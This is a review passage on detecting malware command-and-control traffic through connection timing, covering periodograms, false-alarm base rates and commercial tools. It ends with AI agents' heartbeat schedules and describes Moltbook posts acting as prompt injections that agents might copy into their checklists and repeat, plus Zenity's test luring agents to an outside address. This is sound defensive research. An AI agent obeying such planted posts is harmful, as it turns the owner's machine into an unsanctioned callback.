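Connection timing remains visible when traffic is encrypted, because TLS does not change when packets leave. It can also be measured without access to the infected machine. Oškera and colleagues point out that internet providers and operators of public Wi-Fi can't install security software on their customers' computers, so they have only network traffic to work with.

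A timing test also needs no sample of the malware. Conventional detection often relies on signatures, which are patterns taken from malware already caught, or on lists of known C2 addresses. Oškera and colleagues consider address lists inadequate because botnets often change their servers within days. A periodogram works on a server nobody has seen before. This advantage shrinks if a trained classifier makes the final decision, because the classifier needs examples. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025), a study of the attack tool Cobalt Strike, trained its models partly on malicious traffic that the researchers generated with the tool, using the same disguises they wanted to detect.

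Detecting C2 traffic can also give early warning. AsSadhan and colleagues argue that this traffic comes before the attack, so a defender who detects it can find the members of a botnet before they harm a target. How early the warning comes depends on the interval between check-ins. Walker's test needs about 14 contacts, which takes a quarter of an hour for a bot that checks in every minute but days for slow malware like Sality. Some bots attack too soon for a warning to help. Oškera and colleagues found that Gafgyt typically starts sending attack traffic within seconds of running.

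An operator can randomise the schedule, but this can make the malware less useful. *Efficient Detection of Real-World Botnets' Command and Control Channels Traffic* (Bashaiwth, AsSadhan and colleagues, 2014) argues that bots with random update times may not get their instructions in time for an attack. *Low-Rate, Flow-Level Periodicity Detection* (Bartlett, Heidemann and Papadopoulos, 2011) similarly argues that malware that hides by connecting less often is generally less effective. Such delays are a real problem for an operator who needs thousands of machines to attack a website at the same moment, but they seem to matter much less to a spy who is copying documents from one office and can wait until tomorrow.

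### Bots built in the laboratory

Gu and colleagues used autocorrelation to look for single infected machines. They divided the traffic between one machine and one server into time windows and recorded four numbers for each window: packets sent, bytes sent, packets received and bytes received. A window with one outgoing packet of 70 bytes and two incoming packets totalling 100 bytes becomes 1, 70, −2, −100, with minus signs for incoming traffic. Their program joined the numbers from all the windows into one series, computed its autocorrelation and counted the peaks. They rejected the simpler method of measuring the variance of the inter-arrival times because it fails if a bot sends several requests per period or if a user happens to visit the same server.

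They wrote the bots themselves, following published descriptions of real ones, and ran them against their own server.

| Bots | Schedule | Length of recording | Detected by autocorrelation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of Bobax, a spam bot | Every minute | 29 minutes | Yes |
| Imitation of a web bot from a CERT report | Every 5 seconds | 25 minutes | Yes |
| Imitation of a proxy botnet | Every 10 minutes | 2.2 hours | Yes |
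| Imitation of Clickbot | Repeated sets of queries | 11.3 hours | Yes |
| Four bots that started at different times | Every 5 minutes | 3.6 hours | Yes |
| Several bots with random waits | None | 19 hours | No |

Gu and colleagues then made the four imitations less regular by delaying every packet by a random amount of up to 10 per cent of the period. In another set of recordings, they also added an irrelevant packet within every ten periods. They report that autocorrelation was relatively robust to both changes.

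To count false alarms, they ran the same test on recordings of real traffic from their university, which they had checked for infections and presumed clean. Two ten-minute recordings produced none. Three longer ones, totalling 5.3 hours, produced 19, 11 and 22. That is 52 of 7,289 web servers, or 0.7 per cent, and about ten false alarms per hour of traffic. Most came from harmless programs that check for news on a timer.

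The false alarms came from real users, so they are better evidence than the detections of what an analyst would face. The researchers chose the bots' intervals, so the detections show that the calculation works on a periodic bot but not how many real bots are periodic.

BotSniffer's main test checks whether machines that contact the same server also act at the same time. If most of them do something suspicious in the same time window, such as scanning for victims or sending spam, they form a "dense crowd". The program keeps a score that rises with each dense crowd and falls with each sparse one, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level. Gu and colleagues accepted a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of a miss, which puts that level at ln(0.99/0.005), or about 5.3. Suppose a crowd is dense with probability 0.8 in a botnet and 0.2 in an ordinary group.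 Each dense crowd then adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and each sparse one subtracts the same amount, so the program raises an alarm once there have been four more dense crowds than sparse ones.

This group test detected both multi-machine web botnets, including the one with random waits, and gave no false alarms on the five campus recordings that contained all kinds of traffic. But it needs several infected machines on the same network, and it reacts to scanning and spam, by which point the bots are already doing damage. The autocorrelation test can detect a single bot that has only checked in.

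AsSadhan and colleagues also used artificial bots, generating traffic from a botnet called TinyP2P with the research tool SLINGbot. They applied Walker's test to the highest peak of the periodogram. They found that the traffic was strongly periodic and that the test worked better when the period was shorter and when the duty cycle, the share of each period in which the bot was active, was larger.

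The formulas in the previous section show how large these effects can be. Take a day divided into one-minute bins. If a bot is active for one minute every hour, the highest peak in the periodogram is about 24 times the variance. The ratio rises to about 50 if the bot is active for one minute every half-hour, because there are twice as many contacts. It rises to about 128 if the bot is active for five consecutive minutes every hour, because a longer burst puts more of its power at the fundamental frequency and less into harmonics. Most beacons are at the low end of this range, where detection is harder, because they exchange a few packets and then go quiet.

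AsSadhan and colleagues also injected random noise and worked out upper and lower limits on the test's performance. Beacons are easier to detect against random noise than on an office network, where much of the harmless traffic is also periodic.

### Recordings of real botnets

Nagarajan and colleagues studied public recordings of traffic from four real botnets that steal banking credentials: Zeus, Citadel, SpyEye and Tinba. They plotted the autocorrelation of many features of the DNS, web and TCP traffic (TCP carries most internet connections) and looked for peaks by eye.

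Every botnet had a strong period in at least one of the three kinds of traffic (web, DNS and TCP), but the kind varied. Citadel was periodic in all three, with a period of 2 in its web traffic and about 11 in its DNS and TCP traffic. SpyEye had a period of 2 in its DNS traffic and only weak signs of one elsewhere. Zeus was periodic only in its web traffic, with a period of 2. Tinba was periodic in its web and TCP traffic. The harmless traffic plotted for comparison had no significant periods.

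Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that these patterns can distinguish the four botnets from one another, and the plots reasonably support this. The study is weaker support for detection by timing because it measures periods in records rather than seconds, as the previous section explained. It also sets no numerical threshold, so it has no false-alarm rate, and it leaves testing on a realistic network with heavy background traffic to future work.

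### Live networks

Bashaiwth and colleagues applied the periodogram test to live traffic. They recorded more than 11 terabytes at King Saud University over 50 days from December 2012, when more than 10,000 machines were active. Testing each port on each machine would have taken too long, so they pooled the traffic of all machines on ports that botnets were known to use. One was port 6667, the usual port for Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-chat system that many early botnets used to receive commands.

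They counted packets in one-minute bins over 24 hours and found a peak at a period of 49 minutes. Their test statistic divides the peak by half the periodogram's mean, so both the statistic and its threshold are twice as large as in the previous section's version. The packet count scored 25, just above the threshold of 23 for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The number of distinct addresses scored 44 because it fluctuates less. The researchers then looked for the machine responsible and tested its traffic alone, which raised the packet score to 45. On another day, the same machine had a 42-minute period on port 6970, which some malware uses as a back door.

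Bashaiwth and colleagues reported the machine as a bot. Their evidence shows it was running something on a timer, but they did not examine the machine or identify any malware. The chat traffic went only one way, and they suggest a firewall may have been blocking the replies. An ordinary chat program that keeps trying to reconnect to a blocked server could leave the same trace. The 1 per cent rate is the chance that pure noise would produce such a peak, so it doesn't help distinguish a bot from a harmless periodic program. With no independent check, they could not count false alarms.

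Bartlett and colleagues recorded the connections of a dedicated Windows computer for three days while using it for occasional email and web browsing. At 4 p.m. on the second day, they installed Keyboard Guardian, a commercial keylogger that records what a user types, and set it to email a report every three hours.

They analysed the traffic with wavelets instead of a periodogram. Their program counts new connections in one-second bins, then computes the average and difference of each pair of counts. The averages keep the slow changes in the traffic, and the differences keep the fast ones. Repeating this step on both sets divides the traffic into narrower and narrower frequency bands. Irregular traffic spreads across the bands, while the signal from a program that connects at regular intervals stays concentrated in a few. Each band also keeps some information about when activity happened,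 so the method can estimate when a program started.

The program detected a new periodic signal and placed its start between noon and 9 p.m. on the second day. It gave the period as six hours instead of three because, according to the researchers, it chooses the lowest frequency that passes the threshold. An analyst would still have known roughly which afternoon to investigate. But this was one keylogger on one lightly used computer, and the paper gives no false-alarm count for the test.

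The keylogger's reports made up about a tenth of the computer's connections. Bartlett and colleagues found that their method can detect a periodic program only if it makes up at least 5 to 10 per cent of connections. That limit comes largely from analysing all the traffic together, and grouping flows by destination first would remove most of the competing traffic. They also found that jitter of more than 15 per cent hid a program fairly effectively from anyone watching for up to 60 periods. Watching for longer can counter this, but 60 periods of a three-hour schedule already take seven and a half days.

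Bartlett and colleagues also suggest using timing to choose which machines should get a closer, more resource-intensive inspection. In a test on 500 randomly chosen machines, they looked for those running news-feed readers, which also check for updates on a schedule. Timing ruled out 68 per cent of the machines, leaving about a third to inspect, but it wrongly ruled out 4 per cent of those that did have a reader.

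Later systems for large networks are built around this kind of sorting. BAYWATCH, which Hu and colleagues designed at IBM, applies eight filters in sequence to remove legitimate beaconing and leaves the remaining cases for people to investigate. The group's patent, covered in the previous section, describes the timing stage. The researchers tested BAYWATCH on 30 billion real proxy events from a company with more than 130,000 user devices, averaging roughly 1,500 events per device per day. They report that it reliably exposed malicious beaconing that conventional security tools might have missed.

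Tzaban and Daihes (2020) built MORTON, which combines timing with reputation to search DNS logs for machines that routinely contact disreputable sites. On a large set of company logs, it detected beaconing about as accurately as two other recent systems.

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest figures on how far timing can narrow the search. In live traffic they pooled from several universities, more than 15,000 of the more than 500,000 domain names contacted each day were periodic, so the timing test removed about 97 per cent of the names. The complete system used other evidence to remove more than 99.9 per cent of the rest, leaving an average of ten cases a day for human analysts.

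That other evidence included the history of each domain name and the pattern of contacts around it. To train their classifier, Zhang and colleagues looked up a sample of names on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security companies, and labeled each name with the number of companies that had flagged it. Security companies can take a long time to flag a malicious site, so some of the system's apparent mistakes might be early detections. To allow for this, the researchers looked up names from early 2021 again in December 2022. Ten cases a day is a manageable workload for a security team, but the figure doesn't show how many of those cases were infections or false alarms.

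### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Oškera and colleagues carried out the most detailed recent evaluation. The botnet traffic came from programs contacting their operators' real servers, and the harmless traffic came from the live network of a Czech internet provider. They tested each series of connections with the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, in windows of up to an hour, and treated any series with too few connections or no significant period as harmless. For each remaining series, they computed 44 statistics and used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to classify it as botnet or harmless.

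Accuracy was above 99.9 per cent for most window lengths, but labelling every flow harmless would also have been 99.9 per cent accurate, because the test data contained 61.5 million harmless flows and only about 64,000 from botnets. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of botnet traffic detected, are more informative. For most window lengths, precision was close to 100 per cent and recall was above 90 per cent. If both rates hold for individual flows, the system raised fewer than 60 false alarms on the 61.5 million harmless ones.

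That is far better than any earlier result in this section, but it may partly reflect how the traffic was recorded. The researchers recorded the botnets at a laboratory router and the harmless traffic elsewhere in the network, and they warn that this could affect the timing between packets. A classifier could then score well partly by detecting where the traffic was recorded. They also got precision near 100 per cent on CTU-13, an older public collection from a different team, so the recording location is less likely to explain the whole result.

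Recall on CTU-13 was much worse, often below 60 per cent. Many of its recordings are short and contain few C2 connections, so the timing test classed much of the botnet traffic as harmless before it reached the classifier. The same would happen on a live network with any malware that beacons slowly. A program like Sality waits four hours between contacts, so even the longest window, one hour, can't contain two of them.

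Other groups are replacing the classical statistics with neural networks. Fischer (2025), in *Paper accepted at ARES'25*, describes a study that applied three methods to public datasets and anonymised data from a security company: a time-series method for finding periodic patterns, a neural network for sequences, and models of the same general type as GPT. Fischer reports that these methods detected malicious beaconing better than traditional ones.

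Detection appears to work less well in everyday use. Zderadicka (2026), in *Evaluating the Detection Effectiveness of Network Monitoring Tools Against Modern Command-and-Control Frameworks*, reports that current C2 tools still routinely evade detection by blending into encrypted web traffic. Zderadicka tested three widely used monitoring systems, Zeek, Suricata and Security Onion, in a laboratory with both default and adjusted settings. According to Zderadicka, many security teams use the defaults without clear evidence of how well they work.

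Commercial products include such tests, but vendors treat the results cautiously. Elastic's *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and raises an alert when a statistical model detects beaconing. Elastic rates these alerts as low severity.

Timing can also help check a suspicion raised by other evidence. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, a language-model system classified one domain in the IcedID recording as a C2 server. To check this, the researchers measured the intervals between connections and found that the malware connected on a regular schedule. The reference answers for the exercise did not include that measurement.

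## The case against timing alone: most regular traffic is harmless

The tests in the previous sections find programs that connect on a timer, and most such programs are harmless. An antivirus program checks for new virus definitions on a schedule because they are released at unpredictable times, and malware checks for commands on a schedule for much the same reason.

Haffey and colleagues criticise the common assumption that periodic traffic is inherently suspicious. They also point out that researchers sometimes test detectors on artificial data that excludes legitimate periodic traffic. A detector can look accurate on such data because it only has to separate beacons from irregular browsing.

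### Harmless programs that keep a schedule

In their seven weeks of traffic from the University of Calgary, Haffey and colleagues found 244,569 periodic series of connections. These contained only about 2.5 million of the 15.2 billion connections, or 0.016 per cent. But each series is a separate case for an analyst to explain, and a quarter of a million cases is far too many. They traced some of the traffic to particular services:

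| Source of the traffic | Period |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft services contacting campus machines | 1 minute |
| Steam, a video game client | 1.5 to 2 minutes |
| Skype | 9 minutes |
| Google Hangouts | 9 minutes |
| Apple's push notification service | 15 minutes |
| Two servers synchronising their clocks | 1 day |
| A web proxy checking that a stored file was still valid | 8.8 days |

Other series came from Outlook email, from scheduled uploads of backups and logs, and from update checks by operating systems, antivirus programs and databases. Oprea and colleagues also list web pages that refresh themselves, which can make a browser look automated while its user is away.

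The period alone is a poor way to tell malware from other regular traffic. About 40 per cent of the Calgary series repeated every minute or faster, and 97 per cent had periods under an hour. The Gafgyt bots in the previous section, which averaged one connection a minute, would have been in the most crowded part of that range.

Simple exclusions reduce the number of regular series, but not enough. A C2 beacon starts inside the network and normally gets an answer, so an analyst could drop the series that began outside or got no reply. Peer-to-peer programs, which connect users' machines directly, accounted for 48 per cent of all the series, and the analyst might drop those too. That would still leave about 84,000 series, or roughly 1,750 for each day of recording. Dropping the peer-to-peer series would also have been a mistake, because Haffey and colleagues found two peer-to-peer botnets in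 this traffic, Sality and ZeroAccess. They first noticed Sality because it communicated periodically.

Harmless programs are regular enough for a classifier to tell many of them apart. Koumar and Čejka collected 26,000 samples of periodic traffic in 61 classes, including social networks, file storage, antivirus programs, games and email. They trained a classifier on each sample's period and its packet and byte counts, using XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Oškera and colleagues later used on botnets. The classifier reached 90 per cent on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The period was not the most important feature, so the sizes of the exchanges accounted for much of this success.

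A defender could use such a classifier to recognise familiar programs and exclude their traffic. However, Koumar and Čejka left the handling of unknown classes to future work, and a classifier limited to known classes would mislabel new malware as a familiar program.

### A base-rate example

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when few destinations are malicious. Suppose a company's machines contact 59,000 rare destinations in a day, meaning external sites that are new to the organisation and contacted by few of its machines. Suppose also that five of these are malicious, and that a timing test detects 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

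On average, the test produces 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 correct alerts and 0.01 × 58,995 ≈ 590 false ones a day. Its precision is 4.5 ÷ 594.5, or about 0.8 per cent. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 99 hours to review one day's alerts.

A better detection rate would hardly change this. If the test caught all five malicious destinations, precision would still be only 0.84 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

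| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 590 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 59 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 43% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the test could flag only about one harmless destination in 13,000. The figure of 59,000 comes from the company Oprea and colleagues studied. The other inputs are invented, but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is realistic for a timing test. In the week of traffic Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, about 1.2 per cent of the external machines not identified as malicious were periodic.

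Raising the threshold for regularity usually reduces false alarms caused by random noise, but a harmless program that connects exactly every 60 seconds will be flagged however strict the threshold is.

### Comparing the intervals with a perfect schedule

Oprea and colleagues first tried to find automated connections by looking for inter-arrival times with a small standard deviation. They abandoned this method because a single outlier could make the standard deviation large. Suppose a laptop connects every 300 seconds, sleeps for eight hours, then resumes. One hundred intervals of 300 seconds and one of 28,800 have a standard deviation of about 2,800 seconds, even though the connections were regular whenever the laptop was awake.

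They replaced the standard deviation with a histogram, which counts how many intervals fall into each bin. Fixed bins can separate nearly equal intervals that lie on either side of a boundary, so their program builds the bins from the data. The first interval becomes the "hub" of the first bin. Each later interval joins an existing bin if it is within W seconds of that bin's hub, and otherwise becomes the hub of a new bin.

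The program then compares this histogram with that of a perfectly periodic series, in which every interval falls into the fullest bin. If hᵢ is the observed share of intervals in bin i, kᵢ is the share in the periodic histogram, and mᵢ = (hᵢ + kᵢ)/2, the Jeffrey divergence between them is

d = Σ [hᵢ log(hᵢ/mᵢ) + kᵢ log(kᵢ/mᵢ)]

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. The periodic histogram has only one occupied bin, so the sum depends only on h, the observed share of intervals in the fullest bin. With natural logarithms it simplifies to

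d = 2 ln 2 + h ln h − (1 + h) ln(1 + h)

The distance d is zero when all the intervals are in one bin and grows as more of them fall elsewhere. Oprea and colleagues chose W = 10 seconds and called a series automated if d was below 0.06, which requires about 92 per cent of the intervals to be in the fullest bin. The laptop's series easily counts as automated, with a distance of 0.007, because the length of the outlier no longer affects the result.

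Short lists fail more easily, because a list with one outlier needs at least 12 intervals to pass. In the invented log from the first section, all seven intervals are within 10 seconds of the first, so the distance is zero. If the record of connection 4 is missing, five of the remaining six intervals are in one bin, the distance rises to 0.12 and the series fails. The order of the intervals can also affect the result. If a beacon's intervals vary between 290 and 310 seconds and the first is 290, any interval over 300 starts a new bin.

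They chose these settings using DNS logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, to which the laboratory's experts had added 20 simulated attacks. In these attacks, the researchers had hand-labelled 33 pairs of a machine and a malicious domain as automated, and the settings detected all 33. But on the days reserved for testing, the same settings labelled 16,803 pairs as automated, and only 18 of these were malicious, a precision of about 0.1 per cent, which is lower than in the illustrative example.

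A much stricter test still flagged mostly harmless pairs. With 5-second bins and no outliers allowed, the number of automated pairs on the test days fell to 7,495, of which 15 were malicious. Precision roughly doubled, to 0.2 per cent, but the test now missed six of the 33 malicious pairs in the two sets of days combined.

### Adding rarity and other evidence

The main study used proxy logs from the company with over 100,000 machines. Oprea and colleagues used the January 2014 logs to record which domains the machines normally contacted and to prepare the system, then ran it every day in February. The machines contacted about 600,000 domains a day. They kept only domains that no machine had contacted before and that fewer than ten machines contacted that day, which left about 59,000.

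This step relies on attackers using new and obscure domains. None of the 14,915 attack indicators on the company's list was among the million most popular sites, which supports that assumption. But the step also removes any C2 channel that runs through a popular cloud service, and the researchers acknowledge that popular sites would need a different model.

The timing test found 841 automated domains among the rare ones in February. At least one security company on VirusTotal had reported 144 of them, or 17 per cent. Some of the other 697 may also have been malicious, since attackers can use a domain for some time before VirusTotal lists it. Even so, most of the domains that were both rare and contacted at regular intervals had no known connection to malware.

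For each automated domain, the researchers then measured six other features:

- the number of machines that contacted it
- the number that did so on a regular schedule
- the share of machines whose requests named no referring page, which suggests that nobody clicked a link
- the share that used a rare user-agent or none
- the age of the domain's registration
- the time until the registration expired

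A linear regression combined these features into a score. The domain's age and the rare user-agent were the most informative. The researchers dropped the number of machines on a regular schedule because it added so little information beyond the total number of machines. After the timing test had selected the domains, most of the useful evidence came from features other than timing.

The score still matched VirusTotal's verdicts only imperfectly. In the second half of February, the chosen threshold caught 55 per cent of the reported domains and 11.5 per cent of the unreported ones. But investigation showed that about 85 per cent of the 114 domains the system flagged as likely C2 servers were malicious or suspicious. A stricter threshold raised that share to about 95 per cent but flagged only 19 domains.

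The system started with the 114 domains and used belief propagation to find related ones. It scored the other rare domains that the affected machines had contacted, using evidence such as how soon a machine visited them before or after visiting a known malicious domain, and whether their IP addresses were close together. It added the highest-scoring domain to the list, added every machine that had contacted that domain to the set of affected machines, and repeated. This increased the list to 265 domains, of which 202 were malicious or suspicious.

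The other 63, which the researchers labelled legitimate, included advertising networks, games, browser toolbars and file-sharing trackers. Many had the same features as malware, such as automated connections or a recent registration. Some broke company policy, so an analyst might still have wanted to know about them.

A second run started from 28 malicious domains the company already knew about and flagged 137 more, of which 108 were malicious or suspicious. Together the two runs flagged 375 different domains in the month, about 13 a day, and the researchers confirmed 289, or 77 per cent, as malicious or suspicious. VirusTotal had no report on 98 of the 289, even months later. One domain was detected on 13 February, five days before it was registered, because infected machines were already trying to reach it.

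These results show how much the added evidence helped, but the 77 per cent is not the precision of a timing test, because belief propagation adds domains whether or not their connections are regular, and the second run started with known malware. The "suspicious" category also includes domains that no longer led anywhere and "parked" domains, which have an owner but no real site. Harmless domains can be in either state. The results do not show how many malicious domains the system missed.

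### How much regularity raises the odds

Apruzzese and colleagues tested regularity as a sign of malicious activity more directly, by comparing periodic and aperiodic external machines. They counted a machine as malicious if more than half of the sources on VirusTotal flagged it. On average, 2.7 per cent of the periodic machines were malicious, compared with 0.51 per cent of the aperiodic ones.

Regularity is therefore evidence that a machine is malicious, but it is weak evidence. When the study's daily counts are added up, regularity multiplied the odds that a machine was malicious by between five and six, yet more than 97 per cent of the periodic machines were still not malicious by this measure. About 93 per cent of the malicious machines were not periodic, so a defender who looked only at regular traffic would have missed them. Many of those may never have been C2 servers, since machines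 that send spam or scan for weaknesses can also count as malicious. Others may have beaconed too often to show up as periodic in the study's five-minute bins.

To shorten the list of periodic machines, the researchers grouped those with similar rhythms. They computed the frequency spectrum of each series, scaled it so that the amount of data didn't matter, and clustered series whose spectra were strongly correlated. They also ran Suricata, a program that compares traffic with signatures of known attacks. If Suricata had raised an alert about any member of a cluster, they put every external machine in that cluster on a "graylist" for inspection. They reasoned that variants of the same malware often keep the same schedule even when only one of them matches a signature.

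This reduced the roughly 3,000 periodic machines on a working day to a daily graylist of 31 to 127, of which 3 to 19 were malicious. Over the week, 12.5 per cent of graylist entries were malicious, more than four times the share among all periodic machines. Suricata alone found three or four malicious machines a day. On most days the graylist found several more, but on one day it added none.

However, the improved method's graylists left out 85 per cent of the malicious periodic machines. They contained 84 of 544 over the week, counting each machine once for every day it appeared. The method also can no longer work without an earlier sample of the malware, because it can't select a cluster until a signature has matched something in it.

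### MORTON and BAYWATCH on DNS logs

In *MORTON*, Tzaban, Daihes and colleagues (2020) compared their system with the timing test from BAYWATCH, the IBM system in the previous section, and with a method based on the WARP algorithm. They used a week of DNS logs from 16,000 devices at eight companies. They assumed the devices were clean and added artificial beacons to 5 per cent of them, with intervals of two to 12 hours.

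BAYWATCH and the WARP method test each pair of device and domain name separately. MORTON instead combines all of a device's queries to names without an established reputation. It counts the queries in equal intervals, such as hours, computes the power at each frequency, and passes the result to a neural network trained on examples of infected and clean devices. This lets it detect malware that spreads its contacts over several domains and doesn't contact any one of them regularly.

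| System | AUC | Lowest false-alarm rate with any detections | Beacons detected at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MORTON | 0.85 | below 1% | 77% |
| BAYWATCH's timing test | 0.85 | 14.4% | none |
| WARP method | 0.97 | 3% | none |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen infected case above a randomly chosen clean one. The WARP method has the best AUC but can't operate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The AUC is a poor guide when malware is rare because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones no security team could tolerate.

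The comparison favours MORTON because its neural network was trained on the same kind of artificial beacons it was tested on, and because BAYWATCH's timing test was meant to be used only with the filters that follow it. The result is still useful evidence against timing alone, since it shows how many false alarms a respected periodicity test produces without other filters.

Tzaban and colleagues also ran MORTON for a month on real traffic from 10,000 devices at nine companies. It flagged an average of 36 devices a week. Three experts judged that about 22 of these were running malicious software, 12 were running automated software they could not identify, and two were false alarms. So experts may confirm that something is running on a timer and still not know what it is. No one checked the unflagged devices, so the number of missed infections is unknown.

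In one case, a device infected with spyware called Neshta regularly looked up a legitimate Microsoft address, perhaps to test its internet connection. About 1,500 other devices on the network looked up the same address, but only one of them did so periodically. A filter that excluded every Microsoft address would have removed this evidence of the infection.

### How current tools discount regular traffic

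Elastic, in *Identifying beaconing malware using Elastic* (2023), calls beaconing "neither good nor evil by definition". Its system groups network events by machine and by the program that made the connection, which a flow log can't show, and examines a six-hour window. It applies three main tests:

- whether the connections are regular
- whether the program sends similar amounts of data each time
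- whether it receives similar amounts each time

For slow beacons, the regularity test checks for an autocorrelation close to 1. For beacons with intervals shorter than the time bins, it divides the variance of the counts per bin by their mean. Random arrivals at a constant average rate give a ratio of 1, and regular ones give a ratio near zero. Each program gets one point for each test it passes, up to three. In a trial with real malware, the system flagged Emotet despite its heavy jitter because the amounts of data Emotet sent varied little.

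The resulting alerts need a lot of filtering. Elastic's basic rule excludes 38 named programs, including Outlook, Teams, Microsoft's antivirus program and several Linux updaters. Elastic's *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence* (2023) describes a second rule that requires all three points. Its alerts still have low severity and the tag "Noise: High" in the version updated in September 2026. The rule's guide lists software updates, backups, network monitoring and internal programs that poll for changes as likely sources of false alarms.

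Ignoring programs by name can also hide malware. The basic rule's list of exceptions includes rundll32.exe, a Windows program that runs code from library files. When Elastic tested its system on logs from NOBELIUM, the hacking group behind the SolarWinds attack of 2020, rundll32.exe was the program beaconing. The basic rule would now ignore it, but the high-confidence rule has no exceptions and could still raise an alert if the program earned all three points.

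RITA is a free tool that searches Zeek logs for C2 traffic and ranks connections. Active Countermeasures' *RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics)* describes how the tool gives each connection a beacon score and a severity from low to critical. RITA also looks for very long connections and data hidden in DNS queries, checks destinations against lists of known threats, and labels oddities such as a user-agent that appears in no other connection.

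Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day* demonstrates RITA's ranking on a laboratory recording of a simulated infection. RITA rated three of about 100 connections critical, including the beacon. The company warns that a rare user-agent is not in itself a sign of compromise, because a misconfigured machine or a specialised program can also produce one. A beacon is also much easier to find in such a small laboratory recording than on a company's network.

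### Timing as a filter

Defenders of timing can accept nearly all of this, because few of them propose using timing alone to decide that traffic is malicious. Elastic presents its system as a way to narrow a search and "not as a means for detection". On this view, a precision below 1 per cent is acceptable for a first step that takes little computation. In the illustrative example, one in 11,800 rare destinations was malicious, compared with one in 132 of those the timing test flagged.

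If a second test also caught 90 per cent of malicious destinations and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones, applying it to the 595 alerts would leave about four correct alerts and six false ones. This assumes the two tests make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. A harmless program that one employee has just installed may connect regularly to a rare, recently registered destination, much like the games and toolbars that Oprea and colleagues found.

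The defence is strongest when timing changes the order in which a person examines cases, as in RITA, and weaker when it is used to remove cases before the person sees them. The person can return to a low-ranked case if other evidence turns up, but usually not to a discarded one. This matters because most of the malicious machines that Apruzzese and colleagues counted had no detectable period.

How much periodic traffic tells a defender also depends on where it appears. Haffey and colleagues found relatively few outbound periodic series on the parts of the campus network that staff managed, and many more where people connected their own devices. They recommend that administrators check whether critical systems exchange periodic traffic with unexpected places. The administrator of a database server should be able to explain every timer on it, whereas a student's laptop may have dozens that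 nobody has listed.

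## Do AI agents connect on a regular schedule?

Some AI agents run on a timer, and the documentation for several of them gives the interval. That makes regular connections likely but doesn't show that an analyst would find them in a log. The largest studies of agents' timing measured when agents posted on a social network, which is only indirect evidence of when they connected. The studies also reach different conclusions about what irregular timing means.

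### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is free software that runs in the background on its owner's computer and connects a language model to messaging services, files and other tools. Its documentation page *Heartbeat* gives the default interval between heartbeats as 30 minutes, or one hour for owners who use Anthropic's models through a login or token.

At each heartbeat, the software prompts the model to read and follow a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md, which might include checking the inbox. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards without showing the owner. The heartbeat still runs a full turn of the model. If the model is on a provider's servers, that turn needs a connection, so even an idle agent can produce regular traffic. If the model runs on the owner's machine, an idle heartbeat may produce no outside traffic.

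Owners can give each item on the checklist its own interval. In the documentation's example, the agent checks email every 30 minutes and a calendar every two hours. In a log grouped by destination, its connections would have two different periods.

The software skips a heartbeat if no item is due, the checklist is empty, or the time is outside the hours set by the owner, and it postpones one if the agent is busy. OpenClaw's documentation also describes a version in which a scheduled "proactive check" replaces the heartbeat. That job also runs every 30 minutes by default and waits until the agent is idle.

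Other agents have similar timers, but users generally have to set them up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can repeat a task as often as once a minute on the user's machine or once an hour in the cloud. Nous Research sets a minimum of 60 seconds for its agent's heartbeat. Docker's scheduler for agents also has a one-minute minimum, because each run typically calls a language model. It counts from the schedule's creation, so an hourly job created at 09:17 runs at 10:17 and 11:17. Agents' contacts therefore won't necessarily cluster on the hour.

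### Moltbook as a source of instructions

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. An agent joins by installing a set of instructions from the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes the instruction that adds Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat. If 30 minutes have passed since the last check, the agent should fetch a file from Moltbook's server, follow it, and record the time. The file tells the agent to look at new posts and perhaps comment or write a post.

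Published accounts differ on how often Moltbook agents check in. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), by the security company Tenable, gives an interval of four hours. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by Irregular, a company that studies the security of AI systems, gives a typical range of 30 minutes to four hours. The accounts may differ because Moltbook changed the interval. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of its instructions and found six changes in 40 days.

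Even the 30-minute rule can produce a different period if an agent applies it literally. Suppose a heartbeat starts at 09:00 and the agent records its check at 09:01. At the 09:30 heartbeat only 29 minutes have passed, so the agent doesn't check again until 10:00, and its contacts with Moltbook come an hour apart.

These check-ins have the same form as a beacon, and Moltbook could change the behaviour of many agents at once by editing the heartbeat file. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a redesign of the file at the start of March halved daily posts.

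Unlike victims of malware, the owners installed the instructions on purpose. Irregular compares Moltbook to an "opt-in botnet" and calls its feed an "unauthenticated control plane", because strangers' posts reach the model alongside the site's own instructions. It also describes how one malicious post could have a lasting effect. The agent can edit HEARTBEAT.md, so an agent that follows a planted instruction might copy it into that checklist and repeat it at every heartbeat. An unsanctioned callback that began with a single post would then become periodic.

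### Zenity's test

Security researchers at Zenity Labs tested whether posts on Moltbook could send agents to an outside address. They published posts linking to a harmless page that recorded each visitor's IP address (*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*).

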